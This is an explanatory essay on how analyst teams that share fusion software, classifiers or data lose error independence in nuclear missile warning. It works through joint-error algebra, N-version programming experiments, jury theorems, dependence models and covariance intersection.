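# Common-mode failure when parallel human analysts share automated tools

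## What it means for analyst teams to be independent

Common-mode failure occurs when one shared cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail at once. Engineers guard against it in aircraft and power stations, but it can affect human judgment too. When intelligence services, hospitals and military commands are worried about getting a wrong answer, they often put the same question to several teams and trust the answer more if the teams agree. In nuclear attack warning, for example, officers at several posts assess whether missiles are on their way, and automated systems collect, merge and sort much of the evidence they use.

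An analyst cell, or cell for short, is a person or team that assesses the same question as other teams and reports separately. Suppose one cell tells a commander that an attack has begun, and a minute later a second cell reports the same. If the second cell used different evidence and different tools, its report should make the commander much more confident, because two unrelated mistakes are unlikely to point the same way in the same minute. If both cells read the same verdict off the same software, the second report should perhaps add almost no confidence. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true, and the second report may be worth about as much as the second copy. The commander cannot tell from the reports alone which case applies.

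### Redundancy, shared causes and independent errors

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a job, so that the job still gets done when one of them breaks. Two smoke detectors in a house are redundant. If both draw power from one circuit and its fuse blows, both stop working, which is a common-mode failure. A third detector on that circuit would fail with them, but a battery in either of the existing ones would keep it working.

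Having several teams judge the same question is most useful when their errors are independent, meaning that one team being wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong. If two clerks add up the same column of figures by hand, a slip by one does not change the other's chance of a slip, so matching totals are strong evidence that the sum is right. But if both clerks use a spreadsheet with the same faulty formula, their totals will match even when they are wrong.

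Two careful analyst teams can err independently and still agree nearly always, because both are nearly always right. Frequent agreement is therefore not in itself a sign of trouble. The danger is a joint error, in which every team consulted is wrong on the same case. Independence keeps joint errors rare, but a shared cause can make them nearly as common as errors by a single team.

Organizational independence is different from error independence. Cells are organizationally independent when they sit in different offices, answer to different superiors and draw on separate budgets. This protects against a superior who pressures staff for a convenient answer, or an office that has developed bad habits. It does not protect against a fault in something both offices rely on. Two banks with no owner in common can buy their credit ratings from the same agency and lose money on the same bond. Conversely,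 two analysts at adjoining desks, under one boss, may make nearly independent errors if one works from radar plots and the other from intercepted messages. An organization chart is therefore weak evidence about error independence, and assessing it requires tracing where each cell's information came from. Cells may also be independent with respect to one cause of error but not another, as when two radar crews have separate antennas but share a power grid.

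Nuclear warning teams are well separated organizationally, though only partly for reasons of judgment. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement that the system must always let the president's order reach the forces and must never allow a launch by accident or without the president's authority. The United States therefore keeps a command center in the Pentagon, another at Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha, and airborne posts that could carry on if an attack destroyed the ones on the ground. Having several posts serves "always" because one strike cannot silence them all, and "never" because officers at one post can question what another reports. These two purposes conflict over data. A post that may have to take over from another needs the same picture, but the more faithfully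 the posts share that picture, the less able any of them is to catch an error in it.

### From the sensor to the decision

An error can enter at any of six stages between a sensor and a commander: raw data, fusion, classifier, display, human judgment and report. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, give the fullest recent public account of the US system. Much of that system is secret and they inferred some of its functions from open literature, so their account is best read as an outline, not an exact description of how the parts connect.

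The raw data come first from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and later from ground radars, which track the missile in the middle of its flight. According to Saltini and colleagues, a US alert requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems, for example a satellite and a radar. This rule makes errors independent at the first stage, since sunlight that causes a false detection by an infrared sensor has no effect on a radar. But meeting the requirement takes time. An intercontinental missile arrives in under thirty minutes, and the satellites may be the only source of data until it comes within a radar's view. During those minutes, two cells can easily be looking at the output of one sensor. They may also share the signal processing that turns a sensor's output into a detection.

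The next step is data fusion, which automatically merges reports from several sensors or sources into one picture. The software matches satellite detections with radar tracks, drops those that do not fit, and computes where each missile is heading and when it will land. In the United States, a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment does much of this. According to Saltini and colleagues, it combines all the raw feeds and characterizes the threat. A cell with the merged picture will usually make fewer mistakes than a cell with one radar, but two cells that rely on the same fusion system share its errors, including false tracks, dropped tracks and wrong time stamps. The two-sensor rule does not protect against a fault that arises after the sensors, as false alerts at four US command posts in 1979 and 1980 showed. A direct feed, meaning sensor data that reaches a cell without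 passing through the shared fusion system, would help.

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as missile launch or no launch. Some classifiers apply a simple threshold, such as generating an alert when a heat signature exceeds a set level. Others learn from examples. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Two cells may share a program or a threshold. Even if their programs are separate, they may share training data. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that little data from nuclear crises exists, so two developers working separately could train their classifiers on largely the same few events and simulations.

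The results then go onto a display. A decision aid is any tool that shows its user a finding, score, ranking or recommendation. The judgment it displays is the machine assessment, as distinct from the data it worked on. Two cells that share only the data still have to reach their own judgments, but if they also share the machine assessment, both start from the same answer. They may also share a screen design that puts the same items at the top and leaves off the same doubtful tracks.

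Human judgment is the first stage at which the analyst teams work separately, but their members may have taken the same training course, used the same checklist and heard the same intelligence briefing that morning on how tense things are. The best-known case of a person overruling a warning system occurred in September 1983, when, as Messmer recounts, a Soviet system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the Americans would attack with only five, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested, so he did not report an attack. The system had misclassified sunlight passing through clouds. Petrov's check worked because he drew on knowledge that the system had not given him. But a whole corps of officers can learn from the same manual that a real attack would be large, and they would then all misjudge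 a small one.

The last step is the report, which may be a single word or a level of confidence. If the cells report over an open line, the second cell hears the first before it speaks, and the commander gets a repeat of the first report instead of an independent second one. Short standard forms can also strip out the reasons, so that "high confidence" looks the same from a cell that checked a direct feed as from a cell that read the screen.

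### False alarms, misses and the errors that tools induce

A cell can err by reporting an attack when there is none (a false alarm) or by failing to report one that is under way (a miss). False alarms endanger the "never" part of the always/never requirement, and misses endanger the "always" part. Safeguards that reduce one kind of error often increase the other. For example, a commander who acts only when every cell reports an attack will act on fewer false alarms but will also fail to act on more real attacks.

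False alarms are much easier to study than misses. No country has yet suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been a false alarm and nobody has observed a miss. Crews can practise on simulated attacks, but few public experiments use them. Most measurements of how people fail with automated tools come from fields such as aviation and radiology, where people can find out afterward what was true.

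Researchers in those fields distinguish two errors that a tool can induce in its user. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the tool gives no alert, even though other evidence calls for action. In a commission error, the person follows the tool's incorrect output. Both can result from automation bias, which is following a tool's output instead of checking other available evidence. In attack warning, an omission error produces a miss. A commission error usually produces a false alarm, but it can also produce a miss if the tool labels a real missile as debris and the officer accepts the label.

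Omission errors are harder to notice when several cells make them together. If two cells both report an attack, someone may notice that they agree and ask why. When both see an empty screen, there is no report to question, even though their silence may also be a joint error with a single cause.

### What public sources report about AI in nuclear warning

Sources from 2025 and 2026 agree that early warning has long used automation, but differ on how far it has adopted newer kinds of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop of 30 people from government, research institutes and philanthropy. It describes US use of "classic AI" (programs that follow written rules) to fuse data from multiple command centers for early warning. It adds that the United States is probably exploring machine learning,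 that use of generative AI is unclear, and that no US guidance exists for judging where AI belongs in the nuclear command system.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, appears to contradict this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Much of the conflict is probably about what counts as AI, since rule-based fusion is decades old and many people would just call it software. Shanahan also considered indirect use in the surrounding intelligence and surveillance systems almost certain.

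The 2026 sources support him on that. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that at the Pentagon, AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, puts more emphasis on what has already happened and lists intelligence analysis and decision support among the uses now entering the nuclear enterprise. As of November 2026, Agahi still described early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data.

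The trend is toward more sharing. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call to companies that closed on 24 September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology) sought a tool to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and secret intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The tool is to display new data within five seconds and send alerts with confidence scores to people and other machines. The call does not mention nuclear warning specifically, but it does require the tool to record where each piece of information came from (data provenance). A commander would need that record to tell whether a second assessment was independent or just repeated the first.

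Merging streams of data is the step at which one fault can reach every cell at once. Participants in the 2025 workshop counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI because it only merges data, which seems too relaxed given that risk. Promises of human control do not remove this risk. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not address where the evidence for that decision comes from.

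Outsiders do not know how much the cells in any real warning system share. The public record does not show which cells use which models, or whether two posts that appear to confirm each other run the same classifier on the same fused data. Officials with full access may not know either. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may be unaware that AI has shaped their picture of events.

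## How shared errors reduce the value of agreement

When two cells give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are either both right or both wrong. The value of their agreement therefore depends on how often they are wrong together. A few lines of algebra are enough to calculate that value for two cells that use the same tool.

### Two cells and one tool

Suppose that both cells see the same machine assessment, such as a label marking a track as a missile or as debris. Let q be the probability that the label is wrong. Each cell then makes its own judgment, and it errs with probability a when the tool is wrong and probability b when the tool is right. Usually a is much larger than b, because a wrong label misleads some of the people who see it. A cell's overall error rate, p, is

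p = q·a + (1−q)·b

Now suppose that the cells do not confer, so that once the tool has given its output, a mistake by one cell does not change the other's chance of a mistake. When the tool is wrong, both cells err with probability a². When it is right, both err with probability b². Their joint error, J, is

J = q·a² + (1−q)·b²

If the cells' errors were independent, J would equal p². The difference between the two is

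J − p² = q·(1−q)·(a−b)²

The right-hand side is never negative. It is zero only if the tool is always right or always wrong, or if a equals b, meaning the tool's mistakes don't affect its users. So any tool that is sometimes wrong and influences its users makes joint errors more common than independence would predict.

In a hypothetical example, the tool is wrong on 5% of cases (q = 0.05). A cell errs half the time when the tool is wrong (a = 0.5) and 2% of the time when it is right (b = 0.02). Each cell then errs on 4.4% of cases, and both err on 1.29%. Two independent cells with the same 4.4% error rate would both err on only 0.19%, so sharing the tool makes joint errors nearly seven times as common. About 97% of these joint errors occur on cases the tool gets wrong.

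An organization could instead hide the machine assessment from some of its cells. Cells that see the assessment before they report are aided, and the rest are blind. Suppose a blind cell errs on 10% of cases, more than twice as often as an aided one, because the tool helps. Suppose also, for now, that a blind cell's errors are independent of the tool's and of every other cell's.

| Pair of cells | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | At least one wrong |
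|---|---|---|---|
| Two aided | 1.29% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Two blind | 1.0% | 18% | 19% |
| One aided, one blind | 0.44% | 13.5% | 14% |

Two blind cells are both wrong less often than two aided cells, although each blind cell is much less accurate on its own. The cells in the mixed pair are both wrong about a third as often as those in the aided pair, but they disagree in about one case in seven, compared with one in sixteen for the aided pair. Somebody has to resolve each disagreement, possibly within minutes. The best pair depends on how the commander uses the reports. The mixed pair is best if a false alarm gets through only when both cells are wrong, and the aided pair is best if either cell can set off the alarm alone.

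### What agreement should do to a commander's belief

Joint error rates determine how much a commander should change a belief when two reports match. If 1 in 1,000 ambiguous signals is a real attack (again only an illustration), then 100,000 signals include 100 real attacks and 99,900 false alarms. If the probability that both cells report a real attack is 0.9, they agree on 90 of the real ones. If 1.29% is the rate at which two aided cells both report an attack that is not there, they also agree on about 1,287 false ones. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore 90 out of 1,377, or about 6.5%.

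A commander who assumes that the cells are independent will use 0.19% instead of 1.29%, expect about 193 false agreements, and conclude that the chance of an attack is about 32%, nearly five times the correct figure. People often make this assumption, and fusion software can make the same error when it counts one sensor's data twice.

A second aided cell's report adds some evidence, but much less than it appears to. If a single aided cell reports 95% of real attacks, its report alone justifies a belief of about 2.1% that an attack is real. Agreement from a second aided cell raises this to 6.5%, while agreement from an independent cell of the same quality would raise it to 32%.

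The result depends on the starting belief. In a severe crisis, a commander might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10 before hearing from anyone. If two aided cells then agree that an attack is under way, their agreement justifies raising that estimate to about 89%, whereas assuming their errors are independent would raise it to 98%. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 11% rather than 2%, a large difference for a decision about nuclear retaliation.

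### Hard cases

The figures for blind cells are based on the assumption that the cells' errors are independent of the tool's. This seems too optimistic, because a classifier and a person looking at the raw image may both misread a faint heat source behind broken cloud for the same reason.

In the example, let c be the blind cell's error rate on the cases that the tool gets wrong, and keep its overall error rate at 10%. The joint error of the mixed pair is then 0.2% plus 2.4% times c. If c is 10%, the same as the overall rate, this gives the 0.44% in the table. If c is 30%, joint error more than doubles to 0.92%. If c is above about 45%, hiding the tool from one cell makes joint errors more common than if both cells used it. Anyone designing such a system therefore needs to know how accurate blind reviewers are on the cases the tool gets wrong, because their average accuracy is a poor guide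 to this.

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1970s and 1980s with N-version programming. In this technique several teams write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output wins. Engineers hoped that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope fails even when the teams never communicate. They gave each input a difficulty, defined as the share of all the programmers who might do the job whose program would fail on it. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently. But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, and over the whole range of inputs

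P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance adds to this probability, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. The formula for two aided cells is a special case with two levels of difficulty, b when the tool is right and a when it is wrong.

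*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a hypothetical example in which programs face five possible inputs. One input accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and a randomly chosen program fails on each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Such a program fails 0.58% of the time overall. If two programs failed independently, both would fail 0.0034% of the time, but the actual figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Adding a second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures. Attack warning may well be similar, with a great many easy cases and a few very hard ones.

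Eckhardt and Lee also calculated that, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, a majority vote would need seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the versions failed independently. Adding versions can even increase the risk of error, because a majority vote is more likely than a single version to be wrong on any input where more than half of all programmers would fail.

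The most hopeful result comes from Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They allowed the two programs to come from different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

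If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if the methods failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this for a real system. Even with a positive covariance, two different methods should do better than one method used twice, provided that they are about equally accurate. A poor second method can make the pair do worse than the better method used twice.

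An aided and a blind cell are a pair of this kind, and some evidence suggests that people and machines find different cases hard. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, cite research in which people's decisions correlated more with other people's than with a machine's. They tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately and a second person breaks any tie. The procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people on six existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and rearrest. In their simulations, when human and machine decisions were highly correlated, the procedure could no longer beat both the machine alone and the human majority. None of the datasets involves missile warning, where operators get far less feedback on their mistakes.

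### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of whether people working separately make independent errors. The test used 27 programs that students had written from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions (such as whether a set of echoes fitted inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to unlock the launch of a missile-defense interceptor. The students could consult textbooks but not each other.

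Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases before it entered the experiment. The sets differed between programs, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million more cases and checked the results against those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million. They counted a failure if any of 241 outputs was wrong. Most of these outputs were intermediate results, so a failure did not always mean a wrong launch decision.

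Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, the observed individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed together.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Working separately did not prevent these shared misconceptions, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for them. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, and the most experienced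 real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

Redundancy can still be useful. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if every possible panel of three from the 27 programs decides by majority vote, the average panel is about ten times as reliable as the average single program, though some panels were less reliable than some single programs. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. For analyst cells, the experiment is good evidence that people working separately with no common tool can still fail on the same cases. It does not show how strong the effect would be in a warning crew, whose members have minutes to work rather than the days the programmers had.

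According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with the technique again because language models have reduced the work of writing extra versions. But several versions from one model could easily share that model's misconceptions, much as the students shared theirs.

Leveson later applied the same reasoning to nuclear command in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019). She notes that engineers usually estimate a system's reliability by analyzing its parts separately and combining the results. This works only if the parts operate independently, and she argues that most nuclear command systems violate this condition. She adds that accidents can also happen when every component works exactly as specified, because the designers did not foresee how the components would interact. The probability models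 in this section do not capture such accidents.

Testing cannot easily show whether two cells are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at very high reliability. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that even 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. For a pair of cells, this would mean about 4,600 realistic cases without a joint error.

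### Putting a number on dependence

Designers often want a single figure for how strongly errors go together. The usual one is the correlation coefficient, ρ. For two cells with the same error rate p,

ρ = (J − p²) / (p·(1−p))

The value of ρ is 0 if the cells' errors are independent and 1 if the cells always err together. The two aided cells in the example have a ρ of 0.26.

Statisticians use ρ to convert a number of correlated cells, n, into an effective number:

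effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)·ρ)

If n cells each give a numerical estimate and their errors are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of one estimate divided by n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n−1)·ρ. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective number of cells, which is how many independent cells would produce an average with the same variance. With ρ at 0.26, two cells count as about 1.6 and ten count as about 3. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.8, however many cells are added.

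This figure is suited to cells that report probabilities that are then averaged. It is a poor guide to the chance that all the cells are wrong. For joint error, the two aided cells are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, fewer than the formula gives.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have had to put numbers on dependence for decades, because a plant may have several pumps or valves that can all fail from one cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modeling such failures to a US reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method in use is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable every similar component at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of two components fails with probability Q, then

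P(both fail) ≈ β·Q + ((1−β)·Q)²

The first, shared term is usually the larger. For two cells that each err 4.4% of the time, a β of 10% gives a joint error of about 0.6%, nearly three quarters of it from the shared term. A β of about 27% would give the 1.29% joint error in the example.

Adding a third or fourth component cannot reduce the probability that all components fail below β·Q, because the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. This assumption is too pessimistic for analyst cells, because some will reject a wrong label. In the example, three aided cells are all wrong 0.63% of the time, about half the 1.2% minimum that the model implies. More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, assign separate probabilities to shared causes that disable two components, three components and so on.

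Before they apply the formula, engineers sort components into groups that could fail from the same cause. This step may be more useful to a warning organization than the formula itself. A report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the members of such a group as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A comparable list for analyst cells might include software supplier, training course, data feed and morning briefing. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, analyzed data from the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that human errors in design and maintenance were the main causes of common-mode failure.

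Plant engineers estimate the probability of human error with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. The method covers cases in which one person's error makes a later error more likely, such as when a second operator checks the first one's work. The engineer chooses one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula that converts N, the ordinary probability of the later error, into its probability given the earlier error. The table applies these formulas to cells with an error rate of 4.4%.

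| Level of dependence | Formula | Second cell's error rate after an error by the first | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 4.4% | 0.19% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 9.2% | 0.40% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 18% | 0.79% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 52% | 2.3% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 4.4% |

In the illustrative example, when one aided cell errs, the other has a 29% chance of having erred too. This puts the pair between moderate and high dependence. When both cells have the same error rate, the five dependence levels correspond exactly to correlations of 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1, so an engineer who picks a level is picking a value of ρ by judgment.

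The choice of dependence level matters most when people are very reliable. If each of two cells errs once in 1,000 cases, even "low" dependence makes a joint error about fifty times as likely as it would be under independence. The levels are also unevenly spaced, with nothing between 1/2 and 1. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, criticize THERP for not covering the range of dependence consistently. Yang and Park use experiments to revise the equations in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. For now, the formulas are best treated as a way to make a judgment explicit, not as a measurement of a particular pair of cells.

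### Larger panels and shared evidence

If two cells that share a tool add so little to each other, an organization might consult more of them. The classic argument for large panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) state its modern form in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*: if independent advisers are each right more often than chance, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the panel grows. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a panel of three and 92% in a panel of eleven.

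The theorem requires the advisers' errors to be independent given the true answer. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List examined this condition in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004). Jurors see the evidence rather than the crime, so the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. Dietrich and List therefore assumed that jurors err independently given the evidence, which is much more plausible than independence given the truth. They proved that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors cannot raise this limit, which is usually below 1.

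Missile warning fits the model well. If sunlight on cloud produces a signal that any competent analyst would read as a launch, a thousand analysts will mostly report a launch. Adding analysts reduces errors from carelessness or fatigue, but not errors caused by a misleading signal. Somebody has to bring in different evidence to raise the cap, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

Suppose a third aided cell joins the two in the earlier example, and the three decide by majority vote. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 0.56% of the time. Because they share the tool, it is wrong 2.6% of the time, and adding more cells could only reduce this to 2.5%. When the tool is wrong, each cell is right half the time, so the majority is also right only half the time, however many cells vote. If the tool were slightly more persuasive and misled each cell in 60% of the cases it got wrong,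 a very large panel would err on 5% of all cases, slightly more than the 4.9% for a single cell.

### Unanimity and hidden faults

Very strong agreement can be a reason for doubt. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyzed this effect, now called the paradox of unanimity, using a police line-up as one example. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect stands out, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, confidence in the suspect's guilt rises with each matching identification up to the third, then falls, and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten matching witnesses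 are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Unanimous agreement can be a sign of bias, because honest witnesses make mistakes. When ten people view a guilty suspect in a fair line-up, several of them will usually fail to pick him out. All ten picking him is so unlikely under fair conditions that bias is a better explanation. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant whom all of them found guilty. Their numbers are partly guesses, and they acknowledge that judges who talk to each other are not independent. Sasahara and colleagues illustrate how much disagreement is normal. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time.

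The same calculation applies to attack warning. Suppose, for illustration, that each cell reports an attack in 95% of cases where there is one and 4.4% of cases where there isn't, and that the cells are independent except for a hidden fault in the shared system. The fault is present in 1 case in 1,000 and makes every cell report an attack. Before any cell reports, the chance of a real attack is also 1 in 1,000.

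| Cells that all report an attack | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 26% |

A warning system with three or four posts would never reach the part of the table where confidence falls noticeably. The ceiling on confidence, about 50%, matters more in practice. A real attack and a hidden fault are equally rare in this example, and both produce agreement, so agreement alone cannot distinguish them. If cells almost never missed a real attack, the later fall in confidence would mostly disappear, but the ceiling would remain.

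Gunn and colleagues found a similar limit in cryptography, where a program may repeat a test of whether a number is prime until the calculated chance of error is 1 in 2¹²⁸. Over a month in ordinary computer memory, the chance that a flipped bit makes the test accept every number is more than 2⁸⁰ times that figure. Repeating the test doesn't reduce this risk, because every repetition runs the same damaged code.

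A report that the fault could not have produced has a much larger effect. When the four cells in the table agree, the chance that the attack is real is 45%. If a fifth cell with a direct feed also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 88%, even if that cell is mediocre, reporting 90% of real attacks and 10% of false ones. Adding sixteen agreeing cells on the shared system instead would lower the chance from 45% to 26%.

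## Shared data and fusion, and the US missile-warning record

Cells that share a fusion system share its errors, and a direct feed lets them catch some of those errors. In 1979 and 1980, false attack warnings reached US command posts through a shared computer system, and the officers on duty had a few minutes to decide whether to believe them. Those incidents are the best public evidence of how direct feeds work in practice.

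### How sensor reports become tracks

The main product of a fusion system is a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and velocity, with a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The software builds tracks in a repeating cycle. It first converts all incoming reports to a common clock and a common set of coordinates, because an infrared satellite measures the direction of a bright spot from orbit, while a radar measures distance and bearing from the ground. It then predicts where each object it is already following should be at the time of the new report. If the report falls close enough to a prediction, given the uncertainty in both, the software assigns it to that track. A report that fits no track may start a new one, and the software drops any track that goes too long without a report.

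Matching can go wrong even when every sensor works. In March 1980, staff were running simulations at a PAVE PAWS radar site in the western United States that was not yet operational. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), the system matched one simulated target as real. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that ran the main warning center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, then called a conference of command posts to assess the target.

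Once the software has matched a report to a track, it combines the two in a weighted average, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is variance, the average squared error. If two estimates have variances V₁ and V₂ and their errors are independent, the best weighted average has a variance V, where

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

Two independent estimates of variance 1 therefore combine into one of variance 0.5. Engineers can use the same formula to merge finished tracks from two centers, but these are much less likely to be independent.

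### Counting the same report twice

Suppose two cells each estimate how far downrange a missile will land. Both receive the same radar report, which has a variance of 1.25, and each has a private source with a variance of 5. Each cell combines its two sources correctly and gets an estimate with a variance of 1, because 1/1.25 + 1/5 = 1. The radar report has 80% of the weight in both estimates, and the correlation between the two cells' errors is 0.8.

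A headquarters now averages the two estimates. Because their errors are correlated, the average has a variance of (1 + 0.8)/2, or 0.9. A headquarters that assumed independence would calculate 0.5 and conclude that the second cell had halved the variance, when the true reduction is a tenth. Its 95% range for the landing point would contain that point only about 86% of the time.

The headquarters would get a better estimate by combining the original reports than by averaging the finished estimates. Using the radar report and the two private reports once each would give a variance of 0.83. Averaging the finished estimates counts the radar report twice, which gives it 80% of the weight instead of the optimal 67%.

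Double counting gets worse when cells pass estimates back and forth. If one cell sends its estimate to another and gets it back with no new observations added, it may treat the returned copy as new evidence and halve its stated variance. After ten such exchanges, the stated variance would be about a thousandth of the true one. This overconfidence can also create false objects. If a track's stated variance is too small, the missile's next report may not match it, and the software may then start a second track for the same missile.

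To measure the dependence between two sources, an analyst needs their errors on the same cases, because checking each source's error record separately will not reveal it. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) describes two sources that are strongly correlated even though their largest errors lie in perpendicular directions, and another two that have identical error patterns but are independent.

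### Covariance intersection and what it costs

If the headquarters knows which report both cells used, it can subtract the duplicate. In the example, the two estimates have reciprocal variances of 1 each, and the shared radar report accounts for 0.8 of each. Counting the shared part once gives 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2, or a variance of 0.83, the same as using each original report once. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) describes a similar method, ellipsoidal intersection, which tries to separate what two tracks share from what each adds. But according to the paper, nobody can identify the independent parts of a finished track. A log of where each piece of data came from, like the one the Defense Innovation Unit requested in 2026, would make the subtraction easier.

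Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed in 1997, is a cautious alternative for cases where the correlation is unknown. It replaces the formula for independent estimates with

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1−ω)/V₂

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes V as small as possible. The two weights add up to 1, so the method never counts more than one estimate's worth of information. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the result does not overstate its own precision, whatever the true correlation.

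Covariance intersection combines two estimates of variance 1 into an estimate that also has variance 1. Graf uses this example to show that the method reports no extra precision when the two estimates might be copies of each other. For a single quantity, the combined variance is never lower than the smaller of the two input variances. If one estimate has variance 1 and the other has variance 4, the best choice of ω gives the second estimate no weight.

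The method is more useful when two sources are good at different things. Suppose one estimate has a variance of 1 east–west and 4 north–south, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions, which is more balanced than either source alone. The formula for independent estimates gives 0.8, which would be correct if the sources really were independent. In that case, covariance intersection would have doubled the stated variance unnecessarily.

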